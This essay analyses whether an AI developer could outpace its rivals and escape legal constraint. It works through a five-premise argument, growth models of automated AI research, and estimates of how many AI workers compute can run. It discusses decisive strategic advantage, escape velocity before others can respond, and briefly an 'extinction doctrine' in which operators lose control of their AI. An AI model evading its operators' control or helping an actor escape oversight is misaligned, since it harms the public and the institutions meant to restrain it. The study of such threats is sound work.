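# Could One AI Developer Outpace Its Rivals and the Law?

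## The argument and its five premises

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must compete with each other and obey the laws of the countries where they operate. Some researchers and investors think one company could escape both constraints. AI systems already do some of the work of building better AI systems. A company whose systems did most of that work, or that owned far more computing hardware than anyone else, might improve so quickly that competitors never caught up. It would also change so much between one hearing and the next that courts, regulators and legislatures might act too late or issue orders that nobody could carry out.

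In August 2026 a disputed remark set off a public argument about this possibility. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him about a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) gives the alleged remark as "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, and the company's communications chief called it nonsense. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President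 Trump's AI czar, pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim. Baker's account is secondhand and his sources are anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks.

In a post on X, Amodei agreed that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power. He attributed this to scaling laws, the consistent patterns in how models improve as developers spend more resources on them. He thought open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a partial remedy. But he also argued that fair institutions can spread power out, and that well-designed rules could constrain the leading AI companies while leaving room for smaller ones. Baker, by contrast, worried that regulation might itself leave powerful AI with a few companies and governments.

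### The premises and their terms

Concentration alone does not put a company out of the law's reach. That stronger claim takes five premises:

1. AI research automation, or a large advantage in compute, gives one developer a sudden gain in capability.
2. Rivals cannot close the gap.
3. The developer can turn the gap into economic, political or military power.
4. All of this happens within the law's response time.
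5. Where the law does respond, nobody can enforce it against the developer.

The conclusion is that the developer is beyond effective legal constraint.

A *developer* here is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models. *Compute* is the computing hardware that developers use to train and run those models, and the use of that hardware over time. *AI research automation* means AI systems doing the work of improving AI that human researchers and engineers used to do. If it compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the result is usually called an *intelligence explosion*. Whether this would happen depends on how much progress each additional unit of research effort produces. The compute route in premise 1 does not require an intelligence explosion, because a developer with ten times the hardware of its nearest rival can train larger models and run more copies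 of them even if its researchers are no smarter.

Premise 2 involves two quantities that are easy to confuse. A developer's *lead* is how far ahead it is in calendar time. The *capability gap* is how much more its AI can do than a rival's at the same moment. If capability, on some scale, grows by a factor of *g* each year, then a lead of *L* years produces a gap of *g* to the power *L*. A six-month lead is a gap of about 1.4 times when capability doubles every year, and 10 times when it grows a hundredfold. A rival can therefore stay six months behind and still fall further behind in capability if growth speeds up. *Diffusion*, the spread of a capability from the first developer to others, counteracts this widening.

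A capability gap also does not by itself give a developer power. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace notes that an AI program could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies of it. She describes this as the usual outcome for new technologies. Premise 3 therefore requires the developer to keep its best systems to itself or sell access on terms that leave it in control.

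The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, superiority great enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. The argument requires less, because a developer that wants to ignore a court order has to hold off only one legal system. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction.

*Response time*, in premise 4, is the time a legal institution needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. The *pacing problem* is the broader claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In this case, institutions can be slow to notice a problem because of *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not it releases them. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, authorities may also miss what is going on,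 for instance because firms and academics resist the idea that their research is dangerous.

An August 2026 post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, extends premise 4 from the law to everyone who might push back. It defines "escape velocity" as the self-sustaining level of power that an actor passes before threatened parties can recognize the threat, coordinate and respond. One of the post's examples of a near miss is Napoleon's France, whose expansion slowed, giving its enemies time to form a coalition. The author thinks one actor would be much less likely to end up on top if the same transition to very powerful AI were spread over ten years.

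Premise 5 covers the case where an institution does act. A judgment has effect only if people will enforce it by freezing the accounts, occupying the buildings or switching off the data centers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, thought the authorities had the advantage in force. He wrote that an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

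### What survives if a premise fails

The full conclusion requires all five premises, so doubts about each one compound. As an illustration, someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about 17%. But the premises support different parts of the conclusion, so weaker conclusions could still hold if some premises failed, and several of those would also be bad.

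If premise 1 is false, AI improves at a pace that competitors and officials can keep up with. One firm might still come to dominate the industry, but it would take many years, and others would have many chances to intervene.

If premise 2 is false, several developers advance rapidly together and none outpaces the others, though the industry as a whole could still outpace the law. A government might also join forces with some of them. In the comments under *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation*, one participant expects that if Anthropic and OpenAI stay roughly level, the most likely dominant power is a combination of groups inside the US government and a few critical groups at those companies.

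If only premise 3 fails, the developer has the best models in the world but is about as easy to sue as before.

Premise 5 matters more than premise 4 to whether a developer escapes the law for good. If the law arrives late but officials can still enforce it, the developer goes unconstrained for a time and may do lasting harm, but that period ends. If nobody can enforce the law, the conclusion follows even when the law arrives in good time. Premise 4 is still a large part of the reason for believing premise 5, because delay gives a developer time to gather the money, allies and dependent customers it would need to defy an order. If the authorities catch it early, it is still an ordinary company with bank accounts and leased premises that they can act against.

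### Who the actor is

The five premises fit a company best. An ordinary monopolist controls a market and can raise prices or buy its challengers, but it still pays its fines, and a court can break it up. In Kahn's account, Amodei drew a similar distinction, saying that AI does tend to concentrate economic power but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist. The usual reason to expect a limit is that large organizations become hard to coordinate. A commenter on the escape-velocity post doubts that this limit would hold, because copies of one company's AI could probably coordinate much better than different people, or AIs from different companies, can.

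"The company" may be too vague an answer, however. Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, who can be far fewer. In the narrowest case, only the chief executive controls it. Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort...* (2026) that Amodei is uneasy about how quickly power has concentrated in his industry. If the actor is one executive, a company's internal rules matter as much as public law, because directors or staff may be able to stop that person before a court could.

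The actor could also be a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose steps resemble premises 1 to 3: automated research produces a lead nobody can overcome, the lead yields a decisive strategic advantage, and the winner neutralizes its opponents. In most of the statements the paper collects, the winner is a superpower and its opponents are other states. Winning such a race would not by itself free a government from its own constitution, so the legal question would become whether courts and legislators could still restrain the officials who controlled the AI. The paper also includes one company's view of its own prospects. In a pitch deck reported on by the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic said it believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in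 later cycles. This is premise 2 almost word for word, and it is better sourced than the remark Baker passed on.

Finally, the AI itself might be the actor. Amadori and colleagues treat this as a separate "extinction doctrine", which combines the dominance doctrine's expectations about speed with the view that the operators could not keep their system under control. In that case the developer is one of the victims, and a court order would achieve little even if the developer obeyed it. The five-premise argument assumes that the operators keep control, and its concern is what people would do with AI that follows their instructions.

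### How the idea developed

Premise 1 is the oldest part of the argument. In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later opened his own analysis of the subject with Good's passage. The passage contains nothing about rival owners or law.

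Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. In one route he described, a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and then uses its superiority to stop others from catching up.

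Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether one project could get that far ahead in a series of 2008 blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the main improvements to itself. It emerges only when its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up their own improvement and whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's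 output feeds back into its own ability to improve, and he thought Engelbart's team had lacked fast feedback of this kind.

The two also discussed what lets one competitor pull away from the rest. For example, the gap narrows when information leaks and widens when past wins make the next win easier. They also discussed antitrust action, and Yudkowsky noted that its force depends on how well the authorities monitor and how effectively and quickly they enforce. Their discussion already contained premises 4 and 5 in rough form.

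Hanson was still not persuaded. In a 2011 debate, he thought it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks", according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. Christiano expressed a similar doubt in 2014, after Bostrom's book had made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

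The leading developers are no longer tiny. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in August 2026. If revenue is a crude stand-in for budget, a company of that size would have to multiply that by roughly 150 to reach the same $10 trillion, which is still an enormous jump. Its size also doesn't answer the other half of Christiano's objection, that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology to everyone else long before they could conquer anything with it.

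Bostrom's case for a runaway leader rested on the speed of takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). In the historical examples he considered, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years, and the faster the takeoff, the larger the gap such a lead creates. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a more recent essay, points out that the early literature often described a takeoff lasting hours to weeks, whereas one built on today's language models would more likely take months to years. Several projects might then go through takeoff at once, with none massively ahead. Because laws and lawsuits also often take years, a takeoff of that length weakens premise 2 more than premise 4.

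## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Whether a takeoff lasts months or years depends on how much AI research the AI can do and how much each round of improvement helps with the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop. A developer can run as many copies of a model as its compute allows, so a model that is better or needs less compute gives it a larger research workforce. That workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code. The developer uses them to build the next model, then puts that model to work on research.

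Chan and colleagues focus on software because it makes the feedback loop fast. A developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

Other technologies have helped improve themselves without causing runaway progress. Better computer chips, for example, run the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. Chan and colleagues think AI is different because it could take over more of the work. As AI does more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

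### The growth model

Most formal work on this loop adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research turns into new ideas. Let *A* be the level of software, for example how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, and let *L* be research labour. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. With only human researchers, a company has to keep hiring just to hold the growth rate steady.

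Full automation changes this because labour now grows with the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware runs twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *L*, and adjusting the constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. As software improves, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1.

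The value of *r* gives the direction but not the speed. For the speed, write ε for λ − β and *g* for the growth rate at the moment of full automation. The growth rate rises in proportion to *A*^ε, which means that its reciprocal falls by ε per unit of time. The reciprocal starts at 1/*g*, and it has to reach 1/(*kg*) for growth to become *k* times faster. The time this takes is therefore

(1 − 1/*k*) / (ε*g*)

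In their supplement, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39. They assume software progress doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, which makes *g* about 0.154 per month. With these values, growth becomes twice as fast after about 8 months and ten times as fast after about 15. Their own estimate for the tenfold speed-up is 17 months, because they add up nine successive doublings and hold the growth rate fixed within each one. Once growth is ten times as fast, a year of software progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

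The formula also gives an impossible result as *k* grows without limit. The time approaches 1/(ε*g*), or 16.6 months, so growth would go from tenfold to infinite in less than two months. Chan and colleagues accept that the model fails there, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The tenfold figure also covers only software. Forethought, a research organization, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that about half of recent AI progress came from software and half from additional compute. On that split, if software progress became ten times faster while compute kept growing as before, overall AI progress would become 5.5 times faster.

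### Diminishing returns

Four frictions could slow or stop the loop. The model already includes diminishing returns as β, so the dispute is over the value of *r*. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

We can estimate *r* when growth has stayed steady, because steady growth means that the increase in research effort has just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates *r* using data from computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the number of different people publishing papers in each field as a proxy for research labour. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The projection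 of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half uses the average of its λ and β values.

The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three fields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Even the central estimates imply very different speeds. With β held at 1.01, progress becomes ten times faster after about 29 months if *r* is 1.2, but after about six months if *r* is 1.9.

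The 17-month estimate is sensitive to the average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers who use this model normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, *r* drops just below 1 and the acceleration disappears. If λ is 1 and β falls enough to keep *r* the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 21 months.

Chan and colleagues list several biases in estimates of *r*, which point in different directions. Compute grew very quickly in the years the data cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, pay off only at large scale. Historical estimates may therefore credit software with gains that depended on extra compute, which would make *r* too high for a period when compute barely grows. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training,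 the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. They also use the number of researchers without adjusting for ability, although one brilliant researcher may find things that a thousand mediocre ones would miss.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate *r* differently and get 1, which is right at the threshold. They count experimental compute as well as staff as research effort, and take both research effort and algorithmic efficiency to have roughly tripled each year. An *r* somewhat above 1 is a reasonable guess, but I would not be surprised by a value below 1.

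### Compute for experiments

Researchers need computer chips to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, many will have to wait to run their tests. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because better researchers choose their experiments well or learn enough from small ones. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

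Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the growth model when the stock of compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

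They then estimated σ from the staff and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. But the companies' largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to full scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ came out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

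The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models, and 27 company-years of data are not enough to determine that. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Their estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

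Software progress could also speed up a lot before a bottleneck limits it. In the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a σ of about 0.83, at which compute eventually sets a limit. Even then, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. That limit would still allow Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up, whereas Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would allow almost none. Davidson accepted in the comments that his case is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

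### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the project would take a fifth of the usual time. Improving the automated part further would not shorten the project. The last tasks left to people can therefore limit the speed of the whole project.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that automation is still uneven. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

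How soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks is disputed. On one benchmark, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate this trend, which would put months-long research projects within AI's reach by mid-2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts imply.

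*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this friction into a growth model. In the model, better technology increases the research that AI can do with each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because all the tasks depend on one another, progress eventually stalls unless the human share keeps shrinking, however cheap AI labour becomes. The model leaves out the experimental compute that worried Whitfill and Wu.

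Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that then stops. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them free, training becomes twice as efficient but can't improve further unless the other process does too. They also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving at roughly the old pace at work with slow or ambiguous feedback. A developer with such AI would meet premise 1 only in part, and its advantage would be harder to turn into power outside the fields where its AI improved rapidly.

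### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' projection, by the time progress was ten times faster, software would be doubling about every two weeks, or six or seven times during a three-month training run. A developer that had to train a new model from scratch for every round of improvement would need each round to improve software about a hundredfold to maintain that pace.

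A developer can get around this by improving an existing model through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep speeding them up. Chan and colleagues also mention both approaches but say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

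*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth depends on the generation time, which is the time needed to go round the loop once. In the standard model, every gain feeds back instantly. In reality, improvements arrive in steps, and if each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Growth can then speed up enormously without ever becoming infinite.

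Growth could become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Speed would double infinitely many times by the end of the fourth year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink like this. He finds it more plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people in AI research, become exponential but very fast once the research steps could get no shorter, and then level off as AI approached the limits of its algorithms, hardware or data.

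For a developer trying to outpace the law, the speed and length of that exponential phase matter more than whether the curve ever becomes vertical.

### How near the threshold is

The ratio *r* describes what happens after full automation. Before then, while people still do much of the research, each improvement in AI might help researchers enough to produce a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in human labour or compute.

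They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In the data they use, 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They put the return to research at 1, which means that 1% more research effort raises efficiency by 1% and so also adds about 0.065 points. One extra point of capability must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point.

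They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The survey answers were probably too high, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each additional point is increasing. They do not rule out reaching the threshold soon, and Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are approaching it.

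### What developers and evaluators have measured

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research. People also choose what to investigate, design the experiments and interpret the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly miss work such as generating and ranking ideas. A company that automated all its coding could still have to wait for the same few people to decide what to try next.

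A second Anthropic figure measures the automation of research more directly. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share does not measure speed. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone at the old pace, research would have moved about 1.35 times as fast. The share could also rise because AI does extra work that nobody would have bothered with before.

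Estimates of individual productivity are larger and less reliable. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as before, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns that code output is hard to translate into research productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in its *Notes* that the eightfold figure plausibly means researchers became more than twice as productive. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, and a 12-fold gain for individual employees does not make the whole company 12 times faster.

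METR has also tested AI research directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost them about $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and AI was cheaper than people only for budgets of up to $3,300. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

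Another measure is the loss in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. The company says the improvement accelerated steeply in 2026.

AI in general did not necessarily begin to improve just as suddenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved through post-training and reasoning. Any renewed progress looks dramatic after such a flat stretch. He also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it himself. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration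 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The best evidence that automation has already sped up a developer comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

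The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. A doubling can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared and well before AI did much research. The argument therefore depends mostly on METR's attribution to AI, which outsiders cannot check because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

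If METR is right, the growth model's timetable may be too slow. The time to a tenfold speed-up is inversely proportional to the starting rate *g*, so a developer whose software was already improving twice as fast when it reached full automation would need about 7.5 months instead of 15. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion.

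## What a larger stock of computing power buys

A developer could also meet premise 1 through compute alone. If each copy of its model can do a skilled employee's work, more chips let the developer run more copies, which work around the clock and can all switch to a new project at once. This version of the argument depends on how many copies a stock of chips can run and how much they can achieve together.

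### From chips to workers

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used some 480,000 of them to run finished models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips worked at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which gives about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations for each token.

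As a cross-check, Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for customers who reach the model through other software, which gave 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods produced a median of 19 trillion a day, or about 220 million per second.

The next step is to estimate how many tokens make up a human workday. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

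Chan and colleagues use the same method to support their claim that one developer's compute could sustain "at least millions" of top researchers. They start with 10 trillion tokens a day and count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's workday, a figure from a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The 20 million figure is nearly three times Epoch AI's median, although Chan and colleagues start with about half as many tokens.

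The table applies each conversion to the same 19 trillion tokens a day.

| Basis for one workday | Tokens per workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| AI research benchmark | 500,000 | 38 million |
| METR software tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR software tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The choice of workday changes the estimated number of workers by a factor of 33, while Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips changes it by less than a factor of two. An older method, which doesn't use tokens, divides the chips' daily calculations by the number a human brain might perform. It gives only about 100,000 workers, but that is still ten times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts across all the leading AI companies.

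All these workers can do only the tasks that AI can do. Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level model would need no more compute to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much, their figure of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000.

A developer that moved all its chips to its own projects would also have to turn away the customers whose payments help fund the hardware. Epoch AI has warned of a compute crunch that would raise the price of access to the best models. Keeping those models for internal use would then mean giving up even more revenue.

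### More chips and cheaper work

These estimates describe 2025 hardware. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents has since grown much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. Agents keep long documents and histories in memory, and Nvidia's newer chips handle this especially well. If OpenAI's capacity had grown as fast as the world's, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would have risen to about 32 million.

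The gain in practice may be smaller. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 chip can do as much agent work as eight of the older H200s in Epoch AI's model, but in a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. The next generation of chips should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip instead of eight.

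Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If both trends continued for a year, the company could afford about 50 times as many AI workers as good as today's, though it would probably run fewer copies of a better model instead.

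Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. Agents using the most capable models could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

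Those totals cover the whole world. A developer running the most capable models on a tenth of the hardware would have the equivalent of 14 to 70 million full-time employees. Delays in building data centers could also postpone some of this capacity.

### Number, speed and quality

A developer can use its chips to run more copies, run each copy faster or run a better model. The worker estimates count tokens per day, so they don't separate more copies from faster ones. The same output could come from 7 million workers at a human pace or from 700,000 at ten times that pace. Li and Bye's figures are also higher because the copies work nonstop, for 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week.

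AI can generate tokens faster than a person thinks and still take longer to finish a task. Human thought runs at about eight tokens per second by Epoch AI's conversion, so a model that generates 100 per second is about 12 times as fast by that measure. But if the model needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens, generated one after another, to do work that takes a person an hour, it will take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours. More chips let the developer run more copies but do not by themselves make each copy finish sooner.

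*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to show why the number and speed of researchers might both matter. It describes an AI company with as much total compute as today's developers, but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more, much faster researchers to make much more. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

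The comparison is less convincing for the number of researchers than for their speed. A company has to abandon good ideas if it loses most of its researchers, but if it gains a thousand times as many, the new ones may have only worse ideas left to work on.

Extra copies of a model may not make up for a lack of quality. More compute also lets the developer train a larger, better model, but it has to wait for the training run. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. When the bottlenecks are strong, a model that can take over one more task may be worth more than another million copies of the old one.

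### Why a million workers are not a million times faster

In the standard growth model, adding researchers always speeds up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, at 3/4. With that value, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 180 times as fast, and another thousandfold increase would multiply the pace by about 180 again.

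Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot continue without limit. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. He therefore adds a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then

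the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that parallelization technology can absorb)

An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the second number, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for managing teams of AI agents would raise it too, but developing these tools also takes research. When AI improves AI, progress would accelerate as the standard model predicts only if the ceiling rose at least as fast as the supply of researchers. If it rose more slowly, an explosion could take longer or never happen, although automation might still raise the growth rate.

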